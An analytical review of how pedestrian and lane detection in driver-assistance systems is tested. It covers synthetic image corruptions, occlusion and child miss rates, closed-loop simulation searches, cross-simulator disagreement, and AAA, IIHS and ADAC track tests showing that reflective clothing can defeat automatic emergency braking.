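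In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) scored networks that label every pixel, all trained on Cityscapes, on filtered Cityscapes images and on ACDC, a collection of real street images in fog, rain, snow and darkness. They then calculated whether the networks that did well on one also did well on the other.

| Filter | Real condition | Correlation between scores |
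|---|---|---|
| All 15, averaged | All ACDC conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

A correlation of 0.35 means that scores in artificial fog account for only about 12 percent of the differences between networks in real fog. The physics suggests why. In real fog, a pixel's brightness is approximately

I = J·e^(−βd) + A·(1 − e^(−βd))

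where J is the brightness of the object in clear air, A the brightness of the fog, β its density and d the distance. If visibility is 100 metres, by the usual definition that contrast there has dropped to 5 percent, a pedestrian 20 metres away keeps 55 percent of her contrast and one 80 metres away keeps 9 percent. The standard filter lays a pattern of haze over the picture without using distance, so it treats both pedestrians alike. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) separates such filters from simulations that use depth and the physics of light. The poor match for night is less surprising, since the brightness filter makes pictures lighter.

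The frost filter predicted performance in real fog better than the fog filter did, although it only overlays a semi-transparent picture of frost. In *CrowdCC*, the rankings of crowd-counting networks under lens flare and depth-based haze are also surprisingly similar (a rank correlation of 0.94). A high correlation therefore does not mean that two disturbances cause failures in the same way. Some networks may be better at everything, which would make almost any two tests produce similar rankings.

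Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the overall correlation of 0.76 that artificial corruptions are a reliable stand-in for real ones when comparing networks, but they warn about individual conditions. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) argues that the same comparison removes the need to photograph real bad weather. That may be reasonable for choosing between networks early in development, but not for a safety case, because a correlation does not measure how much performance is lost. Networks could rank in the same order in artificial and real fog while missing twice as many people in the real fog.

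### Hidden legs and side views

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) measured how often detectors miss pedestrians when parts of the body are hidden, for example by a parked car. It used images of 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities, with 17 points on each body marked as visible or hidden. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, eight detectors, including three versions of the recent YOLOv12, missed an average of 22 percent of all the pedestrians. The miss rate was 21 percentage points higher when a hip, knee or ankle was hidden, compared with 12 points for the arms and shoulders and 5 for the head.

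Part of this difference may come from the scoring. A detection counts only if its box and the labelled box have an intersection over union of at least 0.5. If the label covers the whole body and the detector draws a box around only the visible upper 45 percent, the detection counts as a miss, even though the car would have some warning that a person was there. The car would still have difficulty judging the distance, because the person's feet are hidden.

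Posture had a smaller effect. The detectors' miss rate was 7 percentage points higher for people with their legs together than for people with their legs apart or bent. It was also higher for people seen from the side than for those seen from the front (by 3 points) or the back (by 6 points). People waiting at the kerb usually have their legs together, and people crossing the road are usually seen from the side. The differences remained when Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the people who appeared larger in the images, so distance does not explain them.

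The confidence threshold affected the miss rate far more than posture did. The smaller general-purpose YOLOv12 missed 20 percent of pedestrians at a threshold of 0.25 and 62 percent at 0.75. The best detector, Cascade R-CNN, missed 6 and 11 percent at the same thresholds. But the study does not compare false detections, so some of Cascade R-CNN's advantage could come from a greater tendency to detect pedestrians who are not there.

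### Children, skin tone and clothing

Li and colleagues labelled the people in their four data sets by age and gender, and used existing skin-tone labels for one of the sets. They included only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and barely obscured. The table gives the average miss rates of the eight detectors.

| Group | People in the sample | Missed by day | Missed at night |
|---|---|---|---|
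| Adults | 19,524 | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 591 | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Men | 8,805 | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 7,265 | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Lighter skin | 2,724 | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Darker skin | 789 | 27.2% | 44.0% |

The most consistent result is for children, whom all eight detectors missed more often than adults, by an average of 20 percentage points over day and night. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) had already reported that detectors were clearly worse at detecting children. Khoshkdahan and colleagues put that paper's figure at 1.3 to 1.4 times the adult miss rate, compared with about 1.8 times in Li and colleagues' data. The gap appears to widen by 3 points at night, but the published percentages imply that only 71 of the children appeared at night, so the sampling error in their miss rate is about 11 points either way.

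Li and colleagues suggest that detectors miss children because they take up fewer pixels, but this remains a hypothesis because they did not compare children with equally small adults. With a focal length of 1,200 pixels, an adult 1.75 metres tall is 49 pixels high in the image at 43 metres, as is a child 1.1 metres tall at 27 metres. If a detector needed that many pixels, it would detect the child 16 metres later than the adult. A car that braked at 9 m/s² from the moment of detection could still stop in time for the child at 50 km/h. At 100 km/h, it would stop just short of the adult but hit the child at about 61 km/h.

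The findings on skin tone conflict. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern reported in 2019 that two general detectors performed worse on people with darker skin in one data set. In Li and colleagues' tests of eight other detectors, the average difference was less than half a percentage point. Three of the eight showed a significant difference, and those three missed people with lighter skin more often, by 2 to 4 percentage points. Khoshkdahan and colleagues describe the 2019 result as lower precision in poor light, which is a different measure from miss rate. Li and colleagues' sample included only about 119 people with darker skin at night, too few to settle whether skin tone affects detection in the dark. They found a negligible difference between men and women by day, but at night all eight detectors missed women more often, six of them significantly.

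Neither Li and colleagues nor Khoshkdahan and colleagues labelled clothing. SMIRK's results for a construction worker show that clothing can matter, but results for one simulated man are not enough to establish how much it matters among real pedestrians.

### Lines that look like lane markings

Lane detectors must also distinguish lane markings from the many other lines on roads. Sunlight passing through the gaps in a guard rail casts bright stripes on the road. The white or yellow light of street lamps reflected on a wet surface can resemble paint, and reflected sunlight can wash out the real line. Zhang and colleagues built 94 simulated road scenes with 14 such disturbances. They trained seven lane detectors on 40,000 undisturbed images and compared their results on matching scenes with and without the disturbance. The table shows the losses averaged over the seven detectors, calculated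 from the published results.

| Disturbance | Loss in accuracy | Loss in F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Cracks, repairs, tyre marks, guard rails | 2.6 points | 3.9 points |
| People, cars and bicycles covering the lines | 3.0 points | 7.2 points |
| Shadows | 7.2 points | 12.8 points |
| Reflections | 6.9 points | 13.4 points |

The two scores differ because accuracy counts individual points along a line, while the F1 score counts whole lines, and a line is correct only if more than 85 percent of its points are. If a line falls from 90 to 80 percent correct points, its accuracy drops by 10 percentage points, but it no longer counts as correct in the F1 score.

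A point counts as correct if it lies within 20 pixels of the true line. With the simulated camera, which has a 90-degree view 1,280 pixels wide, that allows an error of 31 centimetres at 10 metres and 94 centimetres at 30 metres. An error of 30 centimetres can take away most of the time a lane departure warning gives the driver, so a car whose detector has a perfect score could still warn too late.

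Severity mattered more than the kind of disturbance. The mildest versions lowered accuracy by 2.5 points on average and the most severe by 19, while F1 fell by 7 and 34 points. The overall average accuracy loss, 5.3 points, is close to the mild end and understates the loss in the worst scenes. In a pilot test with only 100 images per combination, combining two kinds of disturbance lowered the accuracy of one detector, GANet, by 8 to 9 points, compared with 7.5 for one kind alone.

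A detector that loses little is not necessarily the best one in difficult conditions. *MSC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for driving networks that combine several sensors, uses a common measure of resilience:

RS = (A₁ + A₂ + A₃) / (3 · A_clean)

Here A₁ to A₃ are a network's scores at three strengths of disturbance and A_clean is its score on unaltered data. In Zhang and colleagues' results, a similar ratio, average accuracy on disturbed images divided by accuracy on clean ones, is 0.94 for the detector SCNN and 0.91 for GANet. A driver is still better off with GANet, because its accuracy on disturbed images was 81 percent, higher than SCNN's 69 percent on clean ones.

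The 14 disturbances do not include worn or missing paint. Wear reduces the contrast between paint and asphalt until a line breaks up into fragments, which leaves fewer points for the curve-fitting step. Where the paint has gone completely, a detector can fail only by reporting a line that isn't there. Accuracy is undefined in that case because it divides by the number of true line points, which is zero. Tests on unmarked roads would need to count false lines per kilometre instead.

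Several research groups have also deliberately created misleading road markings or images to show how sensitive networks are to small changes. Willers and colleagues note that an attacker who alters the surroundings can affect many cars at once without breaking into any of them. ISO 21448 leaves attacks to security standards, but Abrecht and colleagues use a deliberately altered stop sign to illustrate a triggering condition, because the same brittleness could make the detector fail on a pattern that nobody designed as an attack.

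### How much the remedies help

The most common remedy is augmentation, which adds altered images to the training set. Zhang and colleagues took patches of difficult images where the regions that most influenced the network did not match the real lane lines, and pasted these patches into other training images. This raised the accuracy of two lane detectors in the disturbed scenes by an average of 4.2 points, compared with an average of 1.2 points for more familiar kinds of augmentation, such as changing colours, cutting out pieces or blending two images.

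A remedy should also help against disturbances that were not in the training data. *RESBev* (2026), which aims to improve the robustness of networks that map a car's surroundings from above, checks this by training on fog, excess brightness, lost frames and two kinds of attack, then adding snow, darkness, noise, a failed camera and a third kind of attack in the tests. Without new disturbances in the tests, a good result may show only that the network has learned one particular filter.

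A network can adapt to new conditions with few additional images. Zhang and colleagues took versions of LaneATT trained only in the simulator and trained them further on 100 real images from each of three data sets. The networks' F1 scores rose by 3 to 5 points, which closed between half and three quarters of the gap to versions trained entirely on real images. When networks trained on real images were trained further on simulated ones, their scores rose by 9 to 15 points in the simulator but fell by 0.5 to 1.4 points on real roads. A developer who adapts a network to night or snow therefore has to test it again in dry daytime conditions.

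Cleaning up the image before detection is less reliable. Feldman and colleagues found that existing glare-removal methods made images look better but hardly improved detection and were too slow for driving. Their own method combines glare removal with a second detector trained on emergency lights, and keeps the original detector's output. Tested on two detectors, it raised the average confidence for cars by 0.20 and the lower bound by 0.33, while processing 30 to 50 images a second. Higher confidence helps only when it lifts a real object's score over the detection threshold, and it may lift false detections over it as well.

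Other sensors avoid some of these problems. A thermal camera records the heat people give off, so it needs no light, but a warm background can reduce the contrast. A gated camera sends out a short infrared flash and opens its shutter only when light from a chosen distance returns, which cuts out much of the glare from nearby fog. Both produce images very different from those of an ordinary camera, so the network needs new training data and the safety case needs new evidence.

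Larger networks with more general training are another option, but size alone did little to improve detection of hidden pedestrians in Khoshkdahan and colleagues' tests. At a threshold of 0.25, the large version of YOLOv12 missed 19 percent of pedestrians and the small one missed 20 percent. Both had a miss rate about 33 percentage points higher when an ankle was hidden. Training the small version further on street pedestrians reduced that difference to 21 points, but its overall miss rate rose to 23 percent. Zhang and colleagues also tested four vision-language models, which answer written questions about a scene. Disturbances lowered the quality of their answers, as scored by another language model, by an average of 2 percent. This figure cannot be compared with an error in the position of a lane line.

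### From stored images to a car that brakes

Nearly all of these networks are research models, often trained on public data and run without a car's other systems. CARIAD's network is the closest to a commercial one, and Wolf and colleagues tested it on simulated windscreens, without a braking system. A carmaker may have far more night images than CityPersons, a radar that is unaffected by glare, or a threshold chosen for its own tracker. Its network may also be smaller than the research models, because a car's processor has to process camera images in real time.

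A stored image also does not change in response to the network's output, so these experiments cannot show whether an error would have made the car brake too late. Most report only average scores, which do not show whether the extra misses are scattered or all involve the same pedestrian, such as a child beside a parked van.

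## Tests in closed-loop simulation

In a closed-loop test, the car acts on the network's output, which changes the next image. Engineers usually run these tests in a simulator because the alternative is to test in a real emergency. Tests on stored images are called offline or open-loop tests.

The importance of closed-loop testing depends on the function. Lane keeping assistance steers continuously, so every small error changes what the camera records next. AEB does not affect the car's motion until it brakes, so a recording is as good as a simulation until then. Hard braking pushes the car's nose down. With a camera 1.3 metres above the road, an uncorrected dip of 1 degree makes a pedestrian 20 metres ahead seem about 27 metres away. The system might then release the brakes too early, and a test using a recording made at constant speed would not expose this error. Lane departure warning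 changes the car's path only if the driver responds, so a closed-loop test of it also needs a model of the driver.

### One run, step by step

An engineer first chooses the scenario's parameters, for example a car at 50 km/h, a pedestrian stepping off the kerb 40 metres ahead at 5 km/h, a dry road and low sun. The simulator then repeats the same cycle, perhaps ten times per simulated second:

1. It renders the image that the camera would record and calculates the radar's measurements.
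2. The detector, the tracker and the brake logic process this data as they would in the car.
3. A vehicle model converts any braking command into a new speed and position, allowing for brake delay and tyre grip.
4. The pedestrian moves to the next point on her path.

The car covers 1.4 metres per cycle at first, and each cycle of full braking slows it by about 3 km/h. The run ends when the car has stopped, passed the pedestrian or hit her. Its score may be the impact speed, the smallest distance or the lowest time to collision. Nobody has to label the images, because the simulator stores the exact position of every object.

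### Searching for near-collisions

Testing every combination of five parameters with ten values each would take 100,000 runs, or 139 days at two minutes a run. *Testing Advanced Driver Assistance Systems using Multi-objective Search and Neural Networks* (Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues, 2016) instead used a genetic search to test PeVi, an industrial camera system that warns drivers of pedestrians, in the commercial simulator PreScan.

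The search varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, direction and starting position (two coordinates). It looked for scenarios that minimised three scores: the distance between the car and the pedestrian, the distance between the pedestrian and the warning area in front of the car, and the time to collision. It started with ten random scenarios, kept the best, combined their values in pairs, changed some values at random and ran the new scenarios. One scenario ranked above another only if it was at least as good on all three scores and better on at least one. When scenarios tied, the search favoured those that differed most from the rest.

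A search limited to 150 minutes has time for only about 75 simulation runs. To reduce the number of runs needed, the team trained a surrogate model for each score, a small neural network that predicts the score from the five parameters with a margin of error. The search skips a simulation if even the most favorable score within that margin would not place the scenario among the best. This reduced the average number of runs per generation from 10 to 7.9. Over 40 repetitions, the improvement in results was not statistically significant, although the worst repetition was much better with the surrogates. Training them also required 1,000 simulated scenarios, or about 33 hours of computing, so they save computing time overall only after roughly 50 searches.

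Search with the surrogate clearly beat random testing. In some of the scenarios PeVi missed a pedestrian directly in front of the car, and in others it detected the pedestrian just before the collision. Manual testing had not produced these scenarios. However, none of the three scores measures whether PeVi detected anyone. The search targets near-collisions and finds missed detections incidentally, so it could easily fail to find a weakness that appears only at longer range.

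### Where the failures were

*Testing Vision-Based Control Systems Using Learnable Evolutionary Algorithms* (Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues, 2018) later studied a system that brakes and added road shape, rain or snow, fog and visibility to the search. Every few generations, a decision tree divided all the scenarios so far by simple conditions, such as whether the pedestrian walked faster than 7.2 km/h. The search then continued in the branches where failures were most common. In 15 repetitions of 24 hours each, this method found 731 distinct failures, against 411 without the tree.

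The tree also describes the failure regions in terms engineers can understand. Two of them involved curves with a radius of 15 to 40 metres and a car travelling faster than about 36 km/h. In one region the pedestrian walked slowly in any of a wide range of directions, and in the other the pedestrian moved faster, within a range of only 10 degrees. A pedestrian enters the camera's field of view late on such curves, so engineers at the supplier, IEE, suggested using a camera with a wider view or adding a second one. The study counted a failure when the system detected the pedestrian with more than 50 percent certainty and the car still hit them at over 30 km/h. The regions therefore show where the system reacts too late, not where the network fails to detect a pedestrian at all.

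Part of these regions is also physically impossible. The published speed range goes up to 90 km/h, even on curves. Cornering requires a sideways acceleration of v²/r, which is 15.6 m/s² at 90 km/h on a 40-metre radius. A car whose tyres can provide 9 m/s² could take that curve at no more than about 68 km/h.

Curves did not appear as a failure region in the team's early results because an error in the simulated system's time to collision had caused some collisions to count as harmless. The engineers expected curves to be dangerous, so this error was easier to notice than one that matched their expectations.

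### Failures without a failure rate

About 70 percent of the distinct scenarios that the tree-guided search returned were failures. This figure describes the search, which deliberately concentrates on bad cases. To estimate how often the system would fail in traffic, an engineer has to weight each result:

P ≈ (1/N) Σ fᵢ · p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here fᵢ is 1 if scenario xᵢ failed and 0 otherwise, p is how often the scenario occurs in traffic, and q is how often the test method generates it. Suppose half the test runs take place on tight curves, where 60 percent fail, and half on straight roads, where 2 percent fail. The raw failure rate is 31 percent. If 1 percent of real pedestrian emergencies happen on tight curves and the rest on straight roads, the weighted rate is 2.6 percent.

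With a grid or a random sample, q is known, but in a genetic search it depends on all the earlier results and is hard to calculate. A grid still needs p, which has to come from traffic data, and it can miss a failure region between its points. It makes sense to use search to find weaknesses and a separate random sample to estimate the rate. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. One way to check it is to plant a known defect in the software and see whether the search finds it.

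### Can stored images replace the loop?

In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) compared offline and closed-loop testing on three public networks that convert camera images directly into steering angles. They used pairwise testing to generate 90 scenarios in PreScan from 32 attributes of the road, car, weather and surroundings. A network passed the offline test if its steering error averaged less than 2.5 degrees, and the closed-loop test if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre.

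| Network | Scenarios passed offline | Of these, failed in the loop | Scenarios failed offline | Of these, failed in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 53 | 40 | 37 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 75 | 57 | 15 | 15 |
| Komanda | 66 | 53 | 24 | 23 |

Offline images show the road from a car that is following it correctly. In closed-loop simulation, a small steering error moves the car sideways, so the next image shows the road from the wrong position and the errors accumulate. In one scenario, the steering error on offline images stayed below 1 degree, but in the loop the car drifted more than 1.5 metres from the centre. An average error also leaves out direction, which matters because errors to one side add up, while errors that alternate between left and right largely cancel out.

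In this study, passing offline tests on stored images barely predicted passing in closed-loop simulation. Of the scenarios that passed offline, 77 percent failed in the loop, compared with 83 percent of all scenarios. The high overall failure rate also weakens the paper's other main finding, that large offline errors always led to violations, because most scenarios would have failed anyway.

The offline limit of 2.5 degrees was probably too generous as well. Ul Haq and colleagues derived it from a car that drifts one metre in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h, which is correct if the car travels in a straight line at that angle. But a constant steering error makes the path curve. If the angle is that of the front wheels, a typical car would be about 4 metres off course after 2.7 seconds. The team reports that halving the limit did not change the conclusion, and the weak rank correlation between the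 two tests (below 0.5 for every network) does not depend on any limit.

The study also looked for conditions in which the cheaper offline test would be enough. Its best rule for predicting when the two kinds of test would agree was right 71 percent of the time. This is a strong argument for testing lane keeping in the loop, although production systems usually detect lane lines first and calculate the steering separately. The argument applies less directly to AEB, where errors cannot accumulate through the car's motion before the first braking command.

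### The same tests in two simulators

A closed-loop result also depends on the simulator. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020), Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues ran the PeVi search in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. They reduced the scene to a straight road and one pedestrian, without buildings or shadows. In each simulator, 40 searches produced a total of 400 scenarios, all of them collisions or near misses. PeVi failed to detect the pedestrian in 229 of the PreScan scenarios and 236 of the Pro-SiVIC ones.

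Those totals look similar. The team then ran each simulator's scenarios in the other, and the table shows the results for the missed detections.

| Result in the other simulator | 229 misses from PreScan | 236 misses from Pro-SiVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Missed again, still a near-collision | 78 | 212 |
| Detected, still a near-collision | 45 | 0 |
| No longer a near-collision | 106 | 24 |

Only 34 percent of the failures found in PreScan recurred in Pro-SiVIC, while 90 percent of those found in Pro-SiVIC recurred in PreScan. Another 38 pedestrians whom PeVi had detected in PreScan went undetected in Pro-SiVIC. About 31 percent of all 400 scenarios stopped being near-collisions when rerun in the other simulator, although the starting positions and speeds were meant to be the same. One likely reason is that a search exploits the peculiarities of the simulator it runs in, so its most extreme scenarios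 tend to become milder in another.

Some differences came from the movement of the car and pedestrian. When the Pro-SiVIC scenarios ran in PreScan, the smallest distance between car and pedestrian changed by at least 5 metres in 59 of 400 cases. The lowest time to collision changed by more than 3.5 seconds in nearly half the cases, partly because PeVi's software records 4 seconds whenever the sensor finds nobody. The pedestrians also looked different, since PreScan's was a man with swinging arms and Pro-SiVIC's was a woman in different clothes who ran like a sprinter. The experiment cannot separate the effects of the pedestrians' appearance from those of the changes in movement.

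Only one conclusion about when PeVi fails held in both simulators. It missed the pedestrian in every generated scenario with the car at 72 km/h or more. Borg and colleagues recommend using several simulators, and search scores that depend little on the simulators' sensor models. Using several simulators is sensible, but two can give the same result because both leave out the same thing, such as glare inside the lens. Scores that depend little on sensor models make results easier to reproduce, but those models are what an engineer most needs to check when testing learned perception. PeVi only warns, so its output never changed the car's motion. With a braking system, a difference in detection time would also change the rest of the run.

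### Reconstructed scenes, generated video and real hardware

PreScan and Pro-SiVIC build their scenes from hand-made models. Neural scene reconstruction instead fits a three-dimensional model to images from a real drive and renders the same street from new camera positions. The rendered images are most reliable close to the recorded path. This suits AEB tests, because a braking car mostly stays on that path and reaches each point later. A lane keeping test moves the camera sideways off the path, to views that the recording covers less well. A pedestrian added to the scene also needs plausible lighting and shadows.

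Generated video comes from a network trained to produce driving images, often from a description or a few earlier frames. It can supply unusual scenes at low cost, but engineers are less certain what those scenes contain. If a figure changes shape between frames and the detector stops detecting it, an engineer cannot easily tell whether the detector or the video was at fault.

Both methods need a check beyond whether their images look realistic. A more useful one is to render a recorded drive from its original camera positions, run the detector on both the recording and the rendering, and compare the misses frame by frame. Even a perfect match would leave images rendered from new camera positions untested.

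A hardware-in-the-loop rig connects the car's actual control unit to a simulator, so it tests the production software and its timing. The rig can send images straight to the processor, which bypasses the lens and sensor, or show them to the camera on a screen, which cannot match the brightness of low sun. The rig must also run in real time. Borg and colleagues had trouble with timing even without such hardware. PeVi's model lost about a fifth of the messages that Pro-SiVIC sent 25 times a second. They repeated each scenario 20 times and used the most common result. In a rig, such lost data could look like a missed detection.

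### What a simulator has to prove

A safety case that relies on simulated results needs evidence that the detector makes similar errors in the simulator and on the road. Ul Haq and colleagues made a limited comparison by matching 92 simulated drives to stretches of real video with similar steering angles. They called a pair consistent if a network's average error differed by no more than 2.5 degrees between the two. The share of consistent pairs was 96 percent for the Autumn network, 97 percent for Komanda and 66 percent for Chauffeur. They concluded that simulated images are a reliable alternative to real ones.

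That conclusion is too generous, because 2.5 degrees was also the limit for failing the offline test. On the real video, the networks' average errors were only 0.9 to 1.4 degrees. Chauffeur's error changed by an average of 2 degrees between real and simulated images, which is more than its average error on the real ones. The comparison also covered only sunny weather, whereas the 90 test scenarios added rain, snow and fog.

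For AEB, the permitted difference between simulator and track should come from the braking budget, because losing one image can determine whether the car stops in time. If the detector finds the pedestrian one image too early in the simulator, a scenario that should end in a collision could be recorded as a pass. To check for this, engineers can run the same scenarios on a track and in the simulator, and compare the time of first detection, the gaps in detection, the estimated distance and the braking separately. Comparing only the outcome could hide two errors that cancel out, such as late detection and brakes that are too strong.

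The pairs should include scenarios that the car barely passes or barely fails, since almost any simulator will match the track result when a pedestrian stands in plain view 80 metres away. They should also include drives that nobody used to tune the simulator. If the simulator and track results match in all of 20 independent pairs, the formula for failure-free tests supports a claim of at least 86 percent agreement, but only for the kinds of scenario those pairs represent.

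Neither Ul Haq and colleagues nor Borg and colleagues compared a simulated run with a real car's run in the same scenario. Chauffeur was far more sensitive than Autumn to the difference between real and simulated images, which suggests that a simulator validated with one network may need to be validated again for its successor. A carmaker that retrains its detector would need to repeat at least some of the paired track tests before counting new simulated results as evidence.

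## Track tests of cars on sale

In a track test, a production car drives towards a dummy, and instruments measure the impact speed if the car fails to avoid it. The car has the same windscreen, camera, neural network, radar and brakes as those sold to customers, so testers don't need to show that simulated glare or braking is realistic. Most of the public results come from the American motoring club AAA, its German counterpart ADAC, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. They test finished cars from outside, so they can measure when a car warned and braked but not the output of its detector.

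### How AAA stages an emergency

AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) describes the procedure. The dummy represents an average man, 1.8 metres tall with moving legs, and stands on a low robot platform that steers by satellite positioning. The car approaches at 40 km/h with nothing hiding the dummy from view. The dummy starts 4 metres to the side of the car's centreline, picks up speed over the first metre and then walks at 5 km/h, timed so that the middle of the bumper will hit it unless the car brakes. By these figures, the dummy starts moving 3.6 seconds before the impact, when the car is 40 metres away.

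The driver holds the speed until the collision warning sounds, lifts off the accelerator within half a second, and neither brakes nor steers. A sensor on the brake pedal confirms that the driver does not brake, a microphone records the warning, and positioning equipment measures the distance to the dummy 100 times a second. If the car's speed is off by more than 1.6 km/h in the last five seconds, or the dummy strays more than 10 centimetres from its path, the team repeats the run. Each car gets at least five valid runs in each condition. The main result is whether the car avoided the dummy and, if not, how fast it was going at impact.

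### Four cars by day and at night

AAA ran the same night scenario in 2019 with older versions of the same four models. In 16 runs, none of them warned, braked or avoided the dummy. In 2025 the cars avoided it in 12 of 20 night runs. Chance cannot plausibly explain such a large change, but results differed widely between the cars. The table shows each car's avoided collisions out of five runs, and average warning distances calculated from AAA's results for ordinary clothing.

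| Car | Avoided by day | Avoided at night | Avoided at night, high-visibility clothing | Warning distance by day | Warning distance at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord (2024) | 5 | 2 | 0 | 18.0 m | 9.5 m (3 runs) |
| Toyota Camry (2025) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 22.0 m | 22.3 m |
| Chevrolet Malibu (2025) | 5 | 1 | 3 | 18.5 m | 10.8 m (4 runs) |
| Tesla Model 3 (2025) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 25.2 m | 25.5 m |

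The Camry and the Tesla warned as early at night as by day. The Accord sometimes gave no warning at night, and when it did, the warning came 8.5 metres later than by day. At 40 km/h that is a delay of nearly 0.8 seconds, and full braking has to begin at least 0.62 seconds before the impact to prevent it. The network may not be the only cause. All the night runs used low beam without street lighting, so the results also depended on the headlights, which differ from car to car.

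The cars hit the dummy in 8 of the 20 runs after dark, or 40 percent. In three of those collisions, two with the Accord and one with the Malibu, the car neither warned nor braked. In the other five it did both, but too late or too weakly. Streetsblog USA (2025) incorrectly reported that the systems failed to detect the dummy about 40 percent of the time.

A collision is weak evidence about perception, as two of the Malibu's night runs show. The car began braking 8.9 metres from the dummy in the first run and 8.8 metres from it in the second. It missed the dummy by 1.2 metres in the first run, but in the second it slowed by only about 5 km/h and hit the dummy at 35 km/h. This could have happened because the detector lost the dummy again after braking began, or because the brakes were slow to respond.

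In all five daytime runs, the Tesla gave a warning 24 to 27 metres from the dummy but never applied the emergency brake. It hit the dummy twice, at about 26 km/h. AAA attributes the three avoided collisions to regenerative braking, the drag of an electric motor when the driver lifts off the accelerator. But that drag never exceeded 0.2 g, and a car slowing at 0.2 g needs about 31 metres to stop from 40 km/h, so the Tesla cannot have stopped in time. The dummy probably walked clear of the bumper, with 14 to 22 centimetres to spare. The warnings show that the car had detected a hazard, so a missed detection is unlikely to explain why it didn't apply the emergency brake.

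Lifting off the accelerator also helped the Tesla at night. The car had already slowed to about 31 km/h when its emergency brake came on, on average 3.2 metres from the dummy. A driver looking at a phone might have kept a foot on the accelerator. The Tesla might then have braked earlier, but the procedure cannot test this.

All of these tests were run at 40 km/h. According to Streetsblog USA, more than 80 percent of US pedestrian deaths between 2018 and 2022 were on roads with limits of at least 35 mph (56 km/h). In its best night run, the Accord started braking 9.9 metres from the dummy. If it detected the dummy no earlier at 56 km/h, it would hit it at nearly 30 km/h, even if it braked at 9 m/s².

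### Reflective clothing

For the high-visibility runs, AAA dressed the dummy in a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective strips that met the strictest American standard for road workers. By day the clothes did not worsen the results. At night the four cars together avoided the dummy in 13 of 20 runs, one more than with ordinary clothes, but the Accord did worse. It had responded in three of five night runs with ordinary clothes. With the reflective ones it gave no warning and hit the dummy at full speed in all five.

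Five runs are too few to show whether reflective clothes affect any one car's response. If the clothes had no effect on the Accord, all three of its responses would still occur in the ordinary-clothing runs about one time in twelve. The Malibu's improvement from one avoided collision to three is weaker evidence, since a split at least that favourable to the reflective clothes would occur by chance about one time in four. The case that reflective clothes can defeat a pedestrian brake rests on other tests that found the same thing.

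In January 2025, IIHS reported night tests of three 2023 models at 40 km/h. The Honda CR-V and the Mazda CX-5 hit a pedestrian dummy in the vast majority of runs (Smith, 2025, *High-Visibility Clothes Are 'Invisible' to Autobrake Systems, Says IIHS*). Both at least slowed when the dummy wore black, but drove into it when it wore reflective strips. The Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in every run but one, in which it wore reflective clothing.

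IIHS also varied the road lighting. The Mazda slowed much more with 10 lux of added light than with none or with 20 lux.

In October 2026, ADAC published a test of six cars: the Mercedes CLA, Tesla Model Y, BYD Seal, Hyundai Tucson, Dacia Duster and Opel Astra. ADAC first found the highest speed at which each car could avoid a dummy in ordinary clothes at night, then used that speed as the reference when it changed the clothes.

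| Dummy at night | Result |
|---|---|
| Adult in a shop-bought reflective vest | All six cars avoided it |
| Adult in standard reflective workwear | Nearly all detected it far too late or not at all |
| Child in dark clothes | All six detected it |
| Child in reflective clothes with a school bag | Only the Mercedes detected it when it ran out from behind a parked car |

In the workwear tests, the Mercedes, like the other cars, warned too late or braked too little to prevent the collision entirely, according to Heute's *Notbremssysteme erkennen Kinder mit Warnwesten nicht*.

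ADAC's method is good at revealing the effect of clothes because it tests each car at the highest speed at which it can avoid the dummy, so even a short delay in detection leads to a collision. For the same reason, a collision does not prove that the car failed to detect the dummy. The results also cannot be used to rank the cars, because each drove at its own speed. Ordinary variation could be mistaken for an effect of clothes, since a car that only just stopped once may fail on the next attempt with the dummy dressed the same way. That is unlikely here, because all six cars passed again when the dummy wore the vest.

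Clothing alone may not explain the difference between the child in dark clothes and the child in reflective ones, because the latter also had a school bag, which changes the outline of the body and may carry its own reflectors.

Pedestrians still have good reason to wear reflective clothes. According to ADAC figures reported by tv3.lt, a driver in poor visibility sees a person in dark clothes from about 25 metres and one in reflective clothes from up to 140 metres. At 50 km/h, a driver who reacts in one second and brakes at 9 m/s² needs about 25 metres to stop. A driver who is looking might therefore just stop in time for a person in dark clothes, but could have ample room to stop for one in reflective clothes. Reflective clothes may do the most harm when the driver is not looking and only the automatic brake can stop the car.

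### Why strips might hide a person

All three organisations measured when the car warned, when it braked and whether it hit the dummy. What happened between the camera and the warning has to be inferred from those results, and several explanations fit them.

One explanation is that the strips break up the human outline. David Kidd of IIHS says in Smith's report that strips on moving limbs help drivers recognise a person but "probably confounded" the cars' sensors. ADAC's spokesman said in dpa-AFX's *Notbremssystem übersieht Kinder in Warnkleidung* that its experts suspect strips close to the ground, such as those on work trousers. This would explain why the vest did no harm. But the workwear probably also had more reflective material in total, and separating the two causes would require testing the same area of strip on the chest and on the ankles. Low strips do not defeat every system, since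 AAA's dummy wore reflective trousers too, and three of its four cars did at least as well with them at night as without.

Camera exposure is another possible explanation. Reflective strips send light from the headlights back towards the car, so they appear far brighter in the image than the person wearing them. They can saturate the sensor, and if the camera shortens its exposure to compensate, the rest of the body becomes darker. The effect should disappear by day, as it did in AAA's tests. But exposure doesn't easily explain why none of ADAC's six cars hit the dummy in the vest, which also shines in the headlights, or why the Mazda's performance declined at 20 lux, when street lighting should make the rest of the body easier to see.

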